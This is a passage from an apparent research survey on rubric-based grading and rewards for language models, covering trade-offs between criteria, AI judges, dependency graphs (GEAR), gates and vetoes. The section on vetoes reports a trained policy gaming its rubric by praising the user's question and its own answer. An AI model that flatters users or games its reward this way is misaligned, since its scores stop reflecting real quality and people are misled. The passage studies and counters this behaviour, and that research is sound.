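The rubric allows both weightings, and they produce opposite winners by the same margin. Equal weights would produce a tie. A single answer could pass all four criteria, such as "Take the bus; walking is free but slow." The conflict arises in comparing these two answers, because each is better than the other on at least one criterion.

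### When every weighting agrees

The answer that passes all four criteria Pareto-dominates both A and B, meaning it is at least as good as each of them on every criterion and better on at least one. It scores higher than both under any weighting that gives every criterion positive weight, so nobody needs to know the exact weights to rank it above them.

A rubric writer may know something about the weights without being able to give exact figures. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* represents this knowledge as a set of allowed weightings. For each criterion, let x be +1 if A is better, −1 if B is better and 0 if they are equal. A's lead over B is then:

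lead = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

The rubric supports A as the winner only if A's lead over B is positive under every allowed weighting, and B only if that lead is always negative. In the campus example, the lead ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric supports neither. If the writer also required the first two criteria to carry at least 60% of the total weight, A's lead would be at least 0.20 and A would win. Adding a limit like this can produce a winner where there was none, but it can't change an existing winner, because it only removes weightings from the allowed set.

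HealthBench gives each criterion a fixed number of points, so its rubrics determine a winner except in exact ties, whether or not those points are the right ones. When criteria conflict, a rubric may not determine a winner if it has no weights or if a judge reads the whole list and decides on an overall verdict itself.

Even when all the weightings favor the same answer, it can be the wrong choice if criteria interact. In the physician example from the first section, an answer with a wrong diagnosis was worth 20 without dosage detail and 15 with it. The answer with dosage detail meets one more criterion and is no worse on the others, so it Pareto-dominates, but the physician prefers the answer without it. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes an additive score, and that vetoes, strict priorities and interactions need separate rules.

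### What judges do with undecided pairs

To test whether judges recognise an undecided pair, the same researchers built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion. A program can check all five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In one example, both answers correctly say that 66 is larger than 11. One includes both required supporting facts but exceeds the word limit, while the other is short enough but leaves out a fact.

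In the main test, the judges saw only an exact list of which answer was better on each criterion, not the answers themselves, so they could not misread them. Their instructions were to name a winner only if one answer dominated, to report equality if the answers tied on all five criteria, and otherwise to reply that the pair was undetermined. The prompt banned weights, priorities and majority counts.

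Six open-weight judges, running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled all 2,566 cases of dominance and all 289 cases of equality. But the share of the 1,345 conflicts in which they named a winner ranged from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

The researchers then swapped the two answers' positions and ran the test again. If each conflict is counted once per judge, there were 3,084 cases in which the judge named a winner in at least one order. In 1,652 of these, the judge named a winner in only one order, and in another 855 it chose whichever answer came first both times. The judge picked the same answer in both orders in only 577 cases, and that was always the answer that won on more criteria, although the prompt had banned deciding by majority count.

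A majority count gives every criterion the same weight. If one answer wins on four criteria and loses on the fifth, equal weights give it a lead of 0.60. If the fifth criterion has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, the same answer loses by 0.20. That weighting would be sensible if the fifth criterion were correctness.

Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. The researchers tested three judges on all 243 possible patterns of five criteria, in several formats, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, the judges named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. With reasoning on, they did so in only 2. In one, the judge overlooked a criterion. In the other, the judge noted a four-to-one conflict but chose the majority side anyway.

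Few developers give a judge such a strict rule, though. When asked in an ordinary prompt which answer was better overall, the six judges named a winner in 97% to 100% of the conflicts tested. This broke no instruction, but their choices relied on a trade-off between criteria that the rubric had not supplied.

A stronger judge does this less often. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, the text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders, for 400 cases. Under the strict rule, it named no winners. When the trade-offs were left unspecified and it could answer "undetermined", it named a winner in 176 cases. In 119 of these, or 29.8% of all 400 cases, it did not state the premise that settled the conflict. The prompt allowed but did not require an explanation, and 52 of the 119 replies contained only the criterion verdicts and the winner.

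The model named a winner much more often when the criteria were split unevenly between the two answers. It did so in 5% of cases where each answer won on one criterion, 66% of two-to-one cases and 96% of four-to-one cases. Whenever the split was uneven and the model named a winner, it chose the answer that won on more criteria.

GPT-6.1-sol usually stated a premise for its choice when the answers were more realistic. In a test on 73 pairs of answers to ordinary user requests, it found a conflict in its own criterion scores 37 times and named a winner in 36 of those cases. It stated a premise in 29 of the 36 and omitted it in 6, and one case was unclear. The 29.8% figure therefore probably overstates how often this model would name a winner without stating a premise in ordinary use, although it was even more willing to name a winner in this test.

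### Do people agree with the supported winner?

The 73 pairs come from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), four people judged each pair, two of them crowdworkers and two with a graduate degree in the relevant field. They compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall preference.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* used these ratings to test Pareto dominance without an AI judge. When one answer dominated according to a person's own criterion ratings, that person almost always preferred it overall, and the dominant answer was the wrong choice in only 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). When the researchers replaced the person's criterion ratings with the average of the other three people's, the errors rose to 780 (28.8%). Using one other person's ratings in a similar test gave an error rate of 29.9%, so averaging did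 not cause the increase.

Some of the agreement in the first condition may be a halo effect, because each person gave the criterion ratings and the overall preference together. But the second result is a problem for any rubric scored by someone other than the intended user. Even when the criteria don't conflict, the winner can be wrong for that user because they would have scored the criteria differently.

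AI judges have the same difficulty. On 23 MultiPref pairs, all four people agreed which answer was better on each criterion, and the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol was told to name a winner only if one answer dominated the other, but it named one in 16 of 45 valid replies. In those 16, it applied the rule correctly to its own criterion scores, which showed no conflict. Three smaller reasoning judges did the same in more than half of their valid replies.

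The 23 pairs also show that people settle trade-offs differently. In seven of them, some of the four people preferred one response overall and others preferred the other, although all four agreed on which response each criterion favored. This happened in none of the 50 comparable pairs without a conflict. When several verdicts are reasonable, checking a judge against a single "correct" label can be misleading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed more than one correct rating.

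Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, found a similar gap between criterion scores and human preferences in two datasets used for safety training. They had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers on 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". When the principles favoured only one of the two answers, human annotators still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in the first dataset and 14.4% in the second. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) attributes them to annotators misreading or ignoring the principles. The MultiPref result suggests another explanation, that the annotators would have judged the answers differently from GPT-4o on the same principles.

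In the larger HUMAINE dataset, a rule settles some conflicts. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to talk to two anonymous AI models side by side. They then chose the better model, or a tie, on task performance, communication style, smoothness of interaction, and trust and safety, as well as an overall winner.

Pareto dominance alone settled 78.0% of the 30,425 evaluation comparisons in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. Adding the premise that no criterion counts more than twice as much as another also settled conflicts in which three criteria favoured one model and one favoured the other, raising the total to 80.5%. The table also includes two-to-one conflicts, which a majority count would settle but that premise does not. Their row was calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

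| Criterion ratings | Comparisons with an overall winner | Person preferred the other model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model dominates | 22,437 | 196 | 0.9% |
| Three against one | 723 | 28 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, with one tied | 2,002 | 263 | 13.1% |

A majority count therefore predicts a person's preference fairly well, at least when it uses that person's own ratings. It does worse when safety is outvoted. When safety alone opposed the other three criteria, people sided with it in 14 of 225 cases (6.2%), compared with 14 of 498 (2.8%) when the lone criterion was one of the others. These numbers are small, but the difference is consistent with some people giving safety extra weight.

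### Counting criteria can produce a cycle

With three or more answers, a majority count may not even produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a judge ranks answers A, B and C on three criteria:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | C | B |
| Middle | B | A | C |
| Worst | C | B | A |

Suppose answer A beats answer B on criteria 1 and 2, B beats answer C on criteria 1 and 3, and C beats A on criteria 2 and 3. Each answer loses to another by two criteria to one. If a developer compares two of them and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the order of comparisons decides the result. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785, with voters in place of criteria.

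Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in benchmark results in *Beyond Arrow*. On a set of formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and output length. They found cycles like this in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. However, they searched many combinations of three metrics, so we can't infer from this count how often a particular set of metrics would produce a cycle.

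Pass-or-fail criteria can't produce a cycle this way. The number of criteria on which A beats B, minus the number on which B beats A, equals A's total passes minus B's, and outputs can always be ranked by their totals, possibly with ties. Cycles require criteria with at least three levels, or separate comparisons on each criterion like those in HUMAINE.

Adding up ranks also avoids cycles. With 3 points for best, 2 for middle and 1 for worst, A, B and C each get 6. But this method can make the order of two options depend on a third. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a list of 15 models ranked by their average position on three metrics, Claude 3 Opus fell from above GPT-3.5 to below it, although neither model's results had changed. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. A sum of points on fixed scales has neither problem, because each answer's total depends only on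 that answer. But someone has to decide how many points on one criterion are worth a point on another.

AI judges can also produce cycles when they give only overall preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, mostly when the competing models were close in quality, and more cycles in those of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Random errors in close calls could explain this, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that, for choices by seven models on four tasks, a mixture of several rankings often explained the inconsistencies better than one ranking with random errors. A model that prioritized different criteria at different times would produce such a mixture.

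### Should the judge settle the conflict itself?

Human judges usually name a winner, which is usually what the people relying on them want. In HUMAINE, 65% of comparisons on trust and safety were ties, compared with only 10% of overall verdicts. An AI judge that repeatedly answers "undetermined" would be less useful than a person who makes a sensible choice.

This objection is stronger for long rubrics, because dominance becomes rarer as criteria are added. With five criteria, one answer dominates the other in 62 of the 243 possible patterns of wins, losses and ties, or about 26%. With eleven, the median number in a HealthBench rubric, one dominates in 4,094 of 177,147, or 2.3%. These patterns aren't equally likely in practice, since good answers tend to be good in several ways, but a developer who named a winner only when one answer dominated would probably leave many pairs undecided.

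Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to courts, which have to weigh principles against each other when the rules don't settle a case, and quote the Israeli jurist Aharon Barak's view that the rule of law requires "a measure of discretion". But courts have appeals and precedents to check that discretion, while a training process can copy an annotator's choice into millions of conversations with no review.

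AI judges also use this discretion differently from people. In the two safety datasets, at least two principles favoured different answers in 15% to 20% of the pairs of answers. Buyl and colleagues used these conflicts to work out how each annotator ranked the principles. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered 16% to 53% of the pairs of principles differently from the human annotators, depending on the model and dataset. These are older models, and GPT-4o also supplied the verdicts on each principle, so the exact figures may not hold for current judges.

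Judges also disagree with each other. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user asks for a punchy line for a board meeting promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Three AI judges used OpenAI's full written rules for its models to decide whether responses to such requests complied. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges interpreted the same rules differently.

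Some uses don't need a winner for every pair. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) proposes reporting every model that no other model beats on all objectives, and finds three such models when the objectives are coding, mathematics and following instructions. Training can also leave pairs unranked. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes a method that treats each test a program must pass as a criterion and learns only when one program dominates another. On two of the paper's coding datasets, 14% to 23% of groups of eight programs contained a pair with different test results in which neither program dominated the other. But at most about 1% of groups had differing results without any program dominating another, so conflicts between tests rarely left the method with nothing to learn from. Groups in which all eight programs had identical results also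 gave it nothing to learn from, and these became more common as training went on.

When a developer needs a winner, *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* recommends stating the premise that settles the conflict, such as "correctness outranks brevity", and recording which verdicts depend on it. This gives the developer a verdict with little downside. The record is useful because the overall error rate can hide a higher rate among the verdicts that depend on the premise. In the HUMAINE figures, after the researchers added their premise, the error rate was 1.0% across all verdicts but 3.9% among those that depended on it.

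Declaring the premise in the rubric before grading is better than having the judge explain its choice afterwards. The judge's explanation may be a rationalisation, as Rao and Callison-Burch warned, and it can change from one pair to the next. A premise in the rubric applies to every answer, and a user who disagrees can object to it before anyone uses the scores.

In academic peer review, reviewers score papers on criteria such as novelty and soundness, then give an overall rating. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) quotes an earlier observation that they weight the criteria differently "even when reviewers are given identical instructions". The paper proposes learning one formula from all the reviews and using it to recalculate each review's overall rating from its criterion scores. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses such a formula to measure the gap between each reviewer's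 overall rating and the one their criterion scores imply. Conference organisers have reported large gaps to the people overseeing those reviews so that they can watch the papers more closely.

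## What if one criterion should count only when another is met?

Some criteria should affect the score only when a condition described by another criterion is met. Credit for using evidence has a prerequisite, which is that the answer gets the facts right. A penalty for a missing medical caveat needs activation, meaning that it should apply only if the answer gave medical advice. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Can Lv and colleagues use the term false credit propagation for cases where a criterion adds or removes points even though its condition is not met.

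### Correct verdicts, wrong total

A rubric can give false credit even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose someone asks whether a supplement lowers blood pressure, and the rubric gives 5 points for correctly stating what the trials found and 5 for using trial evidence to support the conclusion. One answer cites the trials but reports the opposite of what they found. The judge correctly gives it no points for the facts and 5 for using evidence, so it scores 0.5. An answer that never mentions the trials scores 0, although it misleads the reader less.

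Penalties can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone asks what the two numbers in a blood pressure reading mean. The rubric gives 10 points for explaining them and takes away 5 for omitting a warning to see a doctor before changing treatment. A correct explanation that recommends no treatment doesn't need the warning, but it still loses half its score for omitting it.

A policy trained on these scores could learn to cite trials whether or not it can report their results accurately, and to attach warnings to every answer.

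### How GEAR discounts a dependent criterion

Lv and colleagues propose GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), which keeps the judge's separate verdicts but combines them differently.

GEAR starts from a graph of the rubric. Each arrow runs from a parent criterion to a child criterion that depends on it. Each of the three types of arrow has a retention factor λ, the share of the child's score that remains if the parent fails. The examples below come from the instructions for the language model that builds the graphs.

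| Type of arrow | λ | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | Suggests a likely muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | Explains that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal | Concludes that low potassium is probably not the main cause |
| Activation | 0 | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy (a penalty) |

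The judge then gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the criterion applies. Working from parents to children, GEAR replaces each p with an adjusted value q:

q(child) = p(child) × [q(parent) + (1 − q(parent)) × λ]

The bracket is an average over two cases. The parent is met with probability q(parent), and the child then keeps its whole score. Otherwise, the child keeps only a share λ of it. A criterion without parents keeps its original score, and the score of a criterion with several parents is multiplied by one bracket for each parent. Multiplying the brackets is exact if the parents are independent and approximate otherwise. In a check on 5,000 HealthBench cases, the approximation changed the final reward by only 0.004 on average.

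The reward is the weighted sum from the first section, with each adjusted value q in place of the judge's verdict.

For example, suppose two criteria have equal weights, and the parent is a strong prerequisite for the child. The judge scores the parent 0.1 and the child 0.9. The plain sum gives a reward of (0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.50. GEAR multiplies the child's score by 0.28, calculated as 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2), which reduces it from 0.9 to 0.252. The reward falls to (0.1 + 0.252) ÷ 2 = 0.176.

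The discount weakens along a chain of prerequisites. Suppose a third criterion also scores 0.9 and has the child as its strong prerequisite. Its adjusted value is 0.361, higher than the child's 0.252, even though the parent at the start of the chain almost certainly failed. Adding a direct arrow from the parent to the third criterion would lower that value to 0.101.

GEAR can shrink a criterion's contribution to zero but can't reverse it, so it can't match the physician in the first section, who counted dosage detail against an answer with the wrong diagnosis. Lv and colleagues also acknowledge that GEAR doesn't cover circular dependencies, so it can't express a joint requirement in which each criterion needs the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* designed its conjunctive grouping for that case, as a later section explains.

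### An unsure judge and a hard cut-off

A simpler rule is a hard gate, which counts the child's score in full if the parent passes and not at all if it fails. This works well when the judge's score for the parent is clearly high or low. The next table repeats the example with the parent's score near the middle of the scale and compares GEAR to a hard gate with a cut-off of 0.5. The child's original score is 0.9 throughout.

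| Parent's score | Child's score under GEAR | Plain sum | GEAR reward | Hard gate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.252 | 0.500 | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| 0.45 | 0.504 | 0.675 | 0.477 | 0.225 |
| 0.55 | 0.576 | 0.725 | 0.563 | 0.725 |

When the parent's score rises from 0.45 to 0.55, GEAR's reward rises by 0.086 and the hard gate's by 0.5. A judge could easily score two equally good answers 0.1 apart. With the hard gate, GRPO would then treat one as far better than the other and train the policy on that difference.

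A hard gate can also hide differences between answers that the policy could learn from. If every answer in a GRPO group fails the parent criterion, none gets credit for the child criterion, so the policy can't learn which answers did better on it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, warns that on very hard tasks a strict gate can leave the policy with nothing to learn from at the start. It recommends multiplying the points for good behaviour by a smooth function of correctness, which is 0 for a completely wrong answer, about 0.31 for a correctness score of 0.5 and about 0.73 for a score of 1.

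### What happened in training

Lv and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with GRPO. They compared the plain sum, GEAR and a hard gate that used the same graphs as GEAR. The training tasks came from HealthBench, WritingBench (long-form writing) and PLawBench (legal case analysis). A judge larger than the one used in training then scored the models' answers to held-out questions. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

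| Model | Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 |
| | Hard gate | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| | GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain sum | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 | 66.6 |
| | Hard gate | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| | GEAR | 62.5 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 73.9 |

GEAR beat the plain sum by 5.5 to 8.4 points, and the hard gate did worse than the plain sum in every comparison. Standard deviations between runs were below one point. The PLawBench test set has only 50 questions, but the methods ranked in the same order on the other two benchmarks. When Lv and colleagues replaced the graph builder and both judges with models from outside the Qwen family, GEAR still led by 5.9 points.

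Under HealthBench's official protocol, which adds up points in the ordinary way, policies trained with GEAR averaged 61.5, compared with 55.2 for those trained on the plain sum. GEAR won even though the other policies were trained to maximise this kind of score. Perhaps discounting the child criteria pushed the policies to learn the basic requirements first, but the experiments don't test this explanation. An additive score also can't show whether the final answers contained less unsupported material. A blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers gives better evidence on this. People preferred the GEAR answer in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, although they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric and were not checking the facts as experts.

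The hard gate did worse in this experiment both because it treated weak prerequisites as absolute and because it used a cut-off. A further test by Lv and colleagues helps to separate these effects. They strengthened all of GEAR's discounts by raising the retention factors to the fourth power, so a child criterion kept about 13% of its score after a failed weak prerequisite and almost nothing after a failed strong one. The average for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.6 to 68.0, still four points above the hard gate. The cut-off therefore probably accounts for close to half of the gap between GEAR and the hard gate.

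A hard gate can work better than a softer one when the parent criterion is easy to check. In *H²R* (2026), a mathematics answer earns 0.6 for a correct result and up to 0.4 more for its reasoning, but nothing if the result is wrong. Accuracy was 45.65% with this hard gate, 41.30% with a softer gate and 39.13% with no gate. Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong answers scored at least 3 on a reasoning measure where 4 earned full credit. The accuracy figures equal 21, 19 and 18 out of 46, which suggests that the test set was small and the differences may be only two or three problems. The result still makes sense, because a known solution leaves little doubt about whether a mathematics answer is right.

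A rubric writer can also put the condition into the child criterion, for example "gives the correct dose of the correct drug". Lv and colleagues rewrote the rubrics this way, using the same dependencies as GEAR, and added up the points as usual. Averaged over both models, the score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Rewording alone produced slightly more than half of GEAR's improvement.

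### Does GEAR remove the right credit?

Lv and colleagues also measured false credit directly, by looking at arrows where the child scored at least 0.5 and the parent scored less. Under the plain sum, each such child contributed 9.2% of the rubric's positive points on average. GEAR reduced this to 0.32%, and the hard gate reduced it to zero.

The cut is larger than the retention factors suggest. A child keeps at least 20% of its score when a single strong prerequisite fails, and at least 60% when a single weak one fails. An average of 3.5% is possible only if most of the false credit came from activation arrows or from children with several failed parents. The paper doesn't break the figure down by type of arrow. Under its instructions for WritingBench and PLawBench, the graph builder should only rarely label criteria as activating conditions, so the figure needs more explanation.

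GEAR also removed a lot of credit that it should have kept. When the parent and child both scored at least 0.5, the child kept only 27% of its score under GEAR and 19% under the hard gate. Under GEAR, one satisfied parent can remove at most half of a child's score unless that parent has itself been discounted, so much of the loss must come from other parents or from failures further up the chain. On 300 human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% of the legitimate credit, while the hard gate kept 23%.

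### Building the graph

HealthBench rubrics list criteria and points but not dependencies. A rubric with 11 criteria has 110 possible dependencies of one criterion on another, too many for people to check across 5,000 rubrics. Lv and colleagues identified the dependencies with Qwen3-8B, the same small model they used as the judge during training. They gave it the question and the rubric but no answers, so the dependency graph is the same for every answer to a question.

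The model first classifies each criterion as a core requirement, extra, penalty or condition. Fixed rules then limit which arrows are possible. A core requirement can be a prerequisite for another core requirement, an extra or a penalty, and a condition can activate an extra or a penalty. An extra can never be a prerequisite for a core requirement. These rules leave about 21 possible arrows per HealthBench rubric. The model labels each one as a weak dependency, a strong dependency, an activation or no dependency, and the software removes invalid arrows and loops. On average, 10.9 arrows remain per rubric, nearly one per criterion.

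Most of the benefit of the arrows came from knowing which criteria depend on which, and less from knowing how strongly. When the researchers rewired the arrows at random, keeping the same number of each type, the average score for Qwen2.5-7B was 65.6, slightly below the plain sum's 66.4. The correct arrows with one shared retention factor raised the score to 70.0, and using the three types of arrow raised it to 72.6.

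Two people checked 180 of the arrows and found 91.7% of them valid. Of the valid ones, 87.3% had the right type, so about 80% of all the arrows checked were valid and had the right type. If these rates hold for HealthBench, a rubric there has about one arrow that should not exist and another with the wrong type. The check did not cover dependencies that the model had missed.

Some mistakes are more dangerous than one would guess from these percentages. In the pregnancy example from the instructions, the parent is "mentions that the patient is pregnant" and the child is a penalty for recommending an unsafe drug. If the user has said that she is pregnant, and the answer recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy, the parent fails and the penalty disappears because λ is 0. An answer that mentions the pregnancy and recommends the same drug receives nearly the full penalty. The penalty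 should depend on whether the patient is pregnant, which is a fact about the question, but the graph can only make it depend on the content of the answer. This is one of the few examples given to the graph builder, so the builder may well produce similar arrows.

### Gates on the whole answer

A developer can avoid drawing a graph by choosing a few criteria that every other criterion depends on. Gunjal and colleagues came close to this. Their prompt for generating rubrics defines an "essential" criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response", but under additive scoring, an answer that misses an essential criterion loses only that criterion's points.

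Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train a model to answer questions about images and classify each grading criterion as essential or additional. An answer gets no reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, it gets the usual weighted sum.

This rule has the same weakness near a cut-off as other hard gates, and an earlier step makes it worse. Before applying the gate, Yu and colleagues rescale the scores on each criterion within a group of answers to make small differences easier to see. For example, a rubric might have two essential criteria for copying text accurately, with the group's scores on each ranging from 0.90 to 0.99. Rescaling lowers an answer that scores 0.98 on both to about 0.94 on each. The answer then counts as only partly meeting two essential criteria and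 gets zero. The method as a whole beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, but no experiment tested the gate separately.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, also work with images, but they make credit depend on avoiding certain mistakes. Gemini-3-Pro writes a rubric for each question that can include "pitfalls", which are common errors or invented details. If the judge confirms that an answer contains one, the answer loses all credit for its final result and for every positive criterion. A technical failure in the judge doesn't count as a violation, which is sensible given how severe the penalty is.

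The gate gives pitfalls far more influence than their weights suggest. An answer that triggers a pitfall, weighted only −1 or −2, loses all its points, while an answer that misses an essential criterion, which can have a weight of 5, loses only that criterion's share. The judge in V-Rubrics also never sees the image. If Gemini misreads a chart and writes a pitfall based on the mistake, the judge cannot detect the error, and correct answers lose all their points. Adding rubrics raised the average score from 66.25 to 68.04, but Tian and colleagues did not measure how much the veto contributed.

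### Vetoes against reward hacking

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, use a veto to stop a policy from gaming its rubric. In early training runs, their policy quickly learned to earn high scores without improving. The researchers examined the answers with unusually high rewards, found recurring patterns, and wrote a rubric to detect two of them: opening with praise for the user's question, and praising the answer itself, as in "this is a high-quality response". Any answer with either feature now gets zero, however good the rest is.

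This veto is a deterrent and doesn't reflect a real dependency between the criteria. A correct explanation that begins with "That's a great question" is still useful, so a score of zero understates its quality. But the zero may be a good training signal, because the policy can easily drop the phrase. A developer who wants to compare finished models with the same rubric should remove the veto first.

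Huang and colleagues report that the veto prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they give no figures comparing training with and without it. They also say their framework can model pairs of criteria that strengthen or weaken each other, but they don't provide a formula or a test.

*CARE* (2026) adds vetoes of this kind during training and multiplies the ordinary rubric score by all of them, so one violation reduces the reward to zero. Each added veto gives the judge another chance to reject a good answer by mistake. If five vetoes each wrongly reject 3% of good answers and their errors are independent, about 14% of good answers get zero.

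### Which dependencies can anyone know in advance?

A careful reader can find some dependencies in the wording of a rubric. For example, a conclusion about potassium depends on reading the potassium result correctly, whatever the answer says. Lv and colleagues' graph builder found at least one dependency in 92% of HealthBench rubrics, 79% of WritingBench rubrics and 71% of PLawBench rubrics. Given the human check, most of these are probably real. Dependencies therefore seem common in rubrics, but we don't know what share of them a model can identify in advance, because nobody has counted the ones it missed.

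In other cases, which prerequisite matters depends on the answer. Suppose two drugs are equally suitable, and the rubric has one criterion for recommending each and a third for giving a correct dose. The dose is useful if the answer recommends either drug. But if GEAR treats both drugs as strong prerequisites, an answer that recommends only one keeps 20% of the dose credit. Lv and colleagues say that GEAR doesn't cover alternatives like this. They tested a version that counts only the best-supported prerequisite, which would handle this case, but its average score was 68.8, compared with 72.6 when every prerequisite counts. A written condition such as "gives a correct dose of either drug" avoids the problem.

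Yu and colleagues have a useful way to catch gates that are too strict. Several models propose criteria for each question, and another step keeps those that most of the models agree on. When a reliable reference answer exists, the model writing the rubric must check that this answer meets every essential criterion. Any essential criterion it fails is wrong or unnecessary. Checking several good answers that take different approaches would be safer, because the reference answer can meet a criterion that excludes another correct answer.

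The patterns that Huang and colleagues found, by contrast, became visible only after the policy had started to exploit the rubric. Nobody could have identified them from the original criteria, so a developer who relies on vetoes has to keep examining high-scoring answers as training continues.

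## Do the weights decide how much each criterion counts?

A criterion worth 10 points does not always have twice the influence of one worth 5. If several criteria test the same quality, their points add up, and that quality counts for more than any single weight suggests. A judge may also separate good answers from bad ones more clearly on one criterion than on another, and that criterion then moves the score more, even if both have the same weight.

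### Overlapping criteria

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two answers about longer hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative but makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria. If the rubric also has one criterion for benefits and one for drawbacks, and all five have equal weight, the less informative answer scores 3/5 and the fuller one 2/5. The recommendation determines 60% of the score, although each criterion has a weight of only 20%.

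Language models often write repetitive rubrics. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is correct and the other contains subtle errors. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 55.6% of pairs without a rubric, but 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the question alone.

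This drop doesn't show how much harm overlap does, because the rubrics could also be too generic or reward the wrong things. When GPT-4o saw sample answers before writing the rubric, accuracy rose to 66.8%, although nothing in that step removed overlap. Ties may also explain why 42.9% is below the 50% expected from random guessing, since two answers that meet the same criteria get the same score and a tie can't be correct.

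Shen and colleagues propose a method that makes rubrics more detailed and removes bad criteria. If more than two of eight sample answers meet a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower ones. The model then removes criteria that largely repeat others. Another filter discards any criterion that favours an answer from the small model Llama3-8B over one from GPT-4o. The average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

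The second filter relies on the stronger model's answer being better on every criterion worth keeping. But a length limit might favour the weaker model and still be a sensible way to choose between two correct answers, so the filter could discard a criterion that is useful only when another is met. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer brevity or caution, and recommend turning it off in those cases.

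The criteria that remain can still be correlated, so the method also adjusts their weights. It calculates a covariance matrix Σ, which shows how the scores on different criteria vary together, and sets the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2) times a vector of ones. This adjustment, called whitening, gives less weight to both criteria when their scores rise and fall together. It needs no human labels.

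The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly. PPE is a set of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers. The last three columns use the new rubrics and differ only in the weights.

| Judge | Benchmark | No rubric | Equal weights | Weights chosen by a language model | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | JudgeBench | 55.6 | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | PPE | 67.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
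| Llama 3.1 405B | JudgeBench | 57.4 | 61.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | PPE | 66.9 | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

Whitening beat equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 points but beat the language model's weights by only 0.9 to 1.3. The smaller advantage did not hold up in *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which kept the criteria and verdicts fixed. Compared with importance scores from a language model, whitening lowered accuracy by 1.00 point with one judge and raised it by 0.27 with another. Yang and colleagues also found that whitening beat equal weights, by 0.9 to 2.7 points on six benchmarks, and did about as well as coarse importance labels from a language model.

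Whitening can also correct for overlap that isn't there. In the invented example from the second section, it would reduce the weight of two criteria whose scores are correlated only because strong models tend to meet both.

### Should repeated criteria count more?

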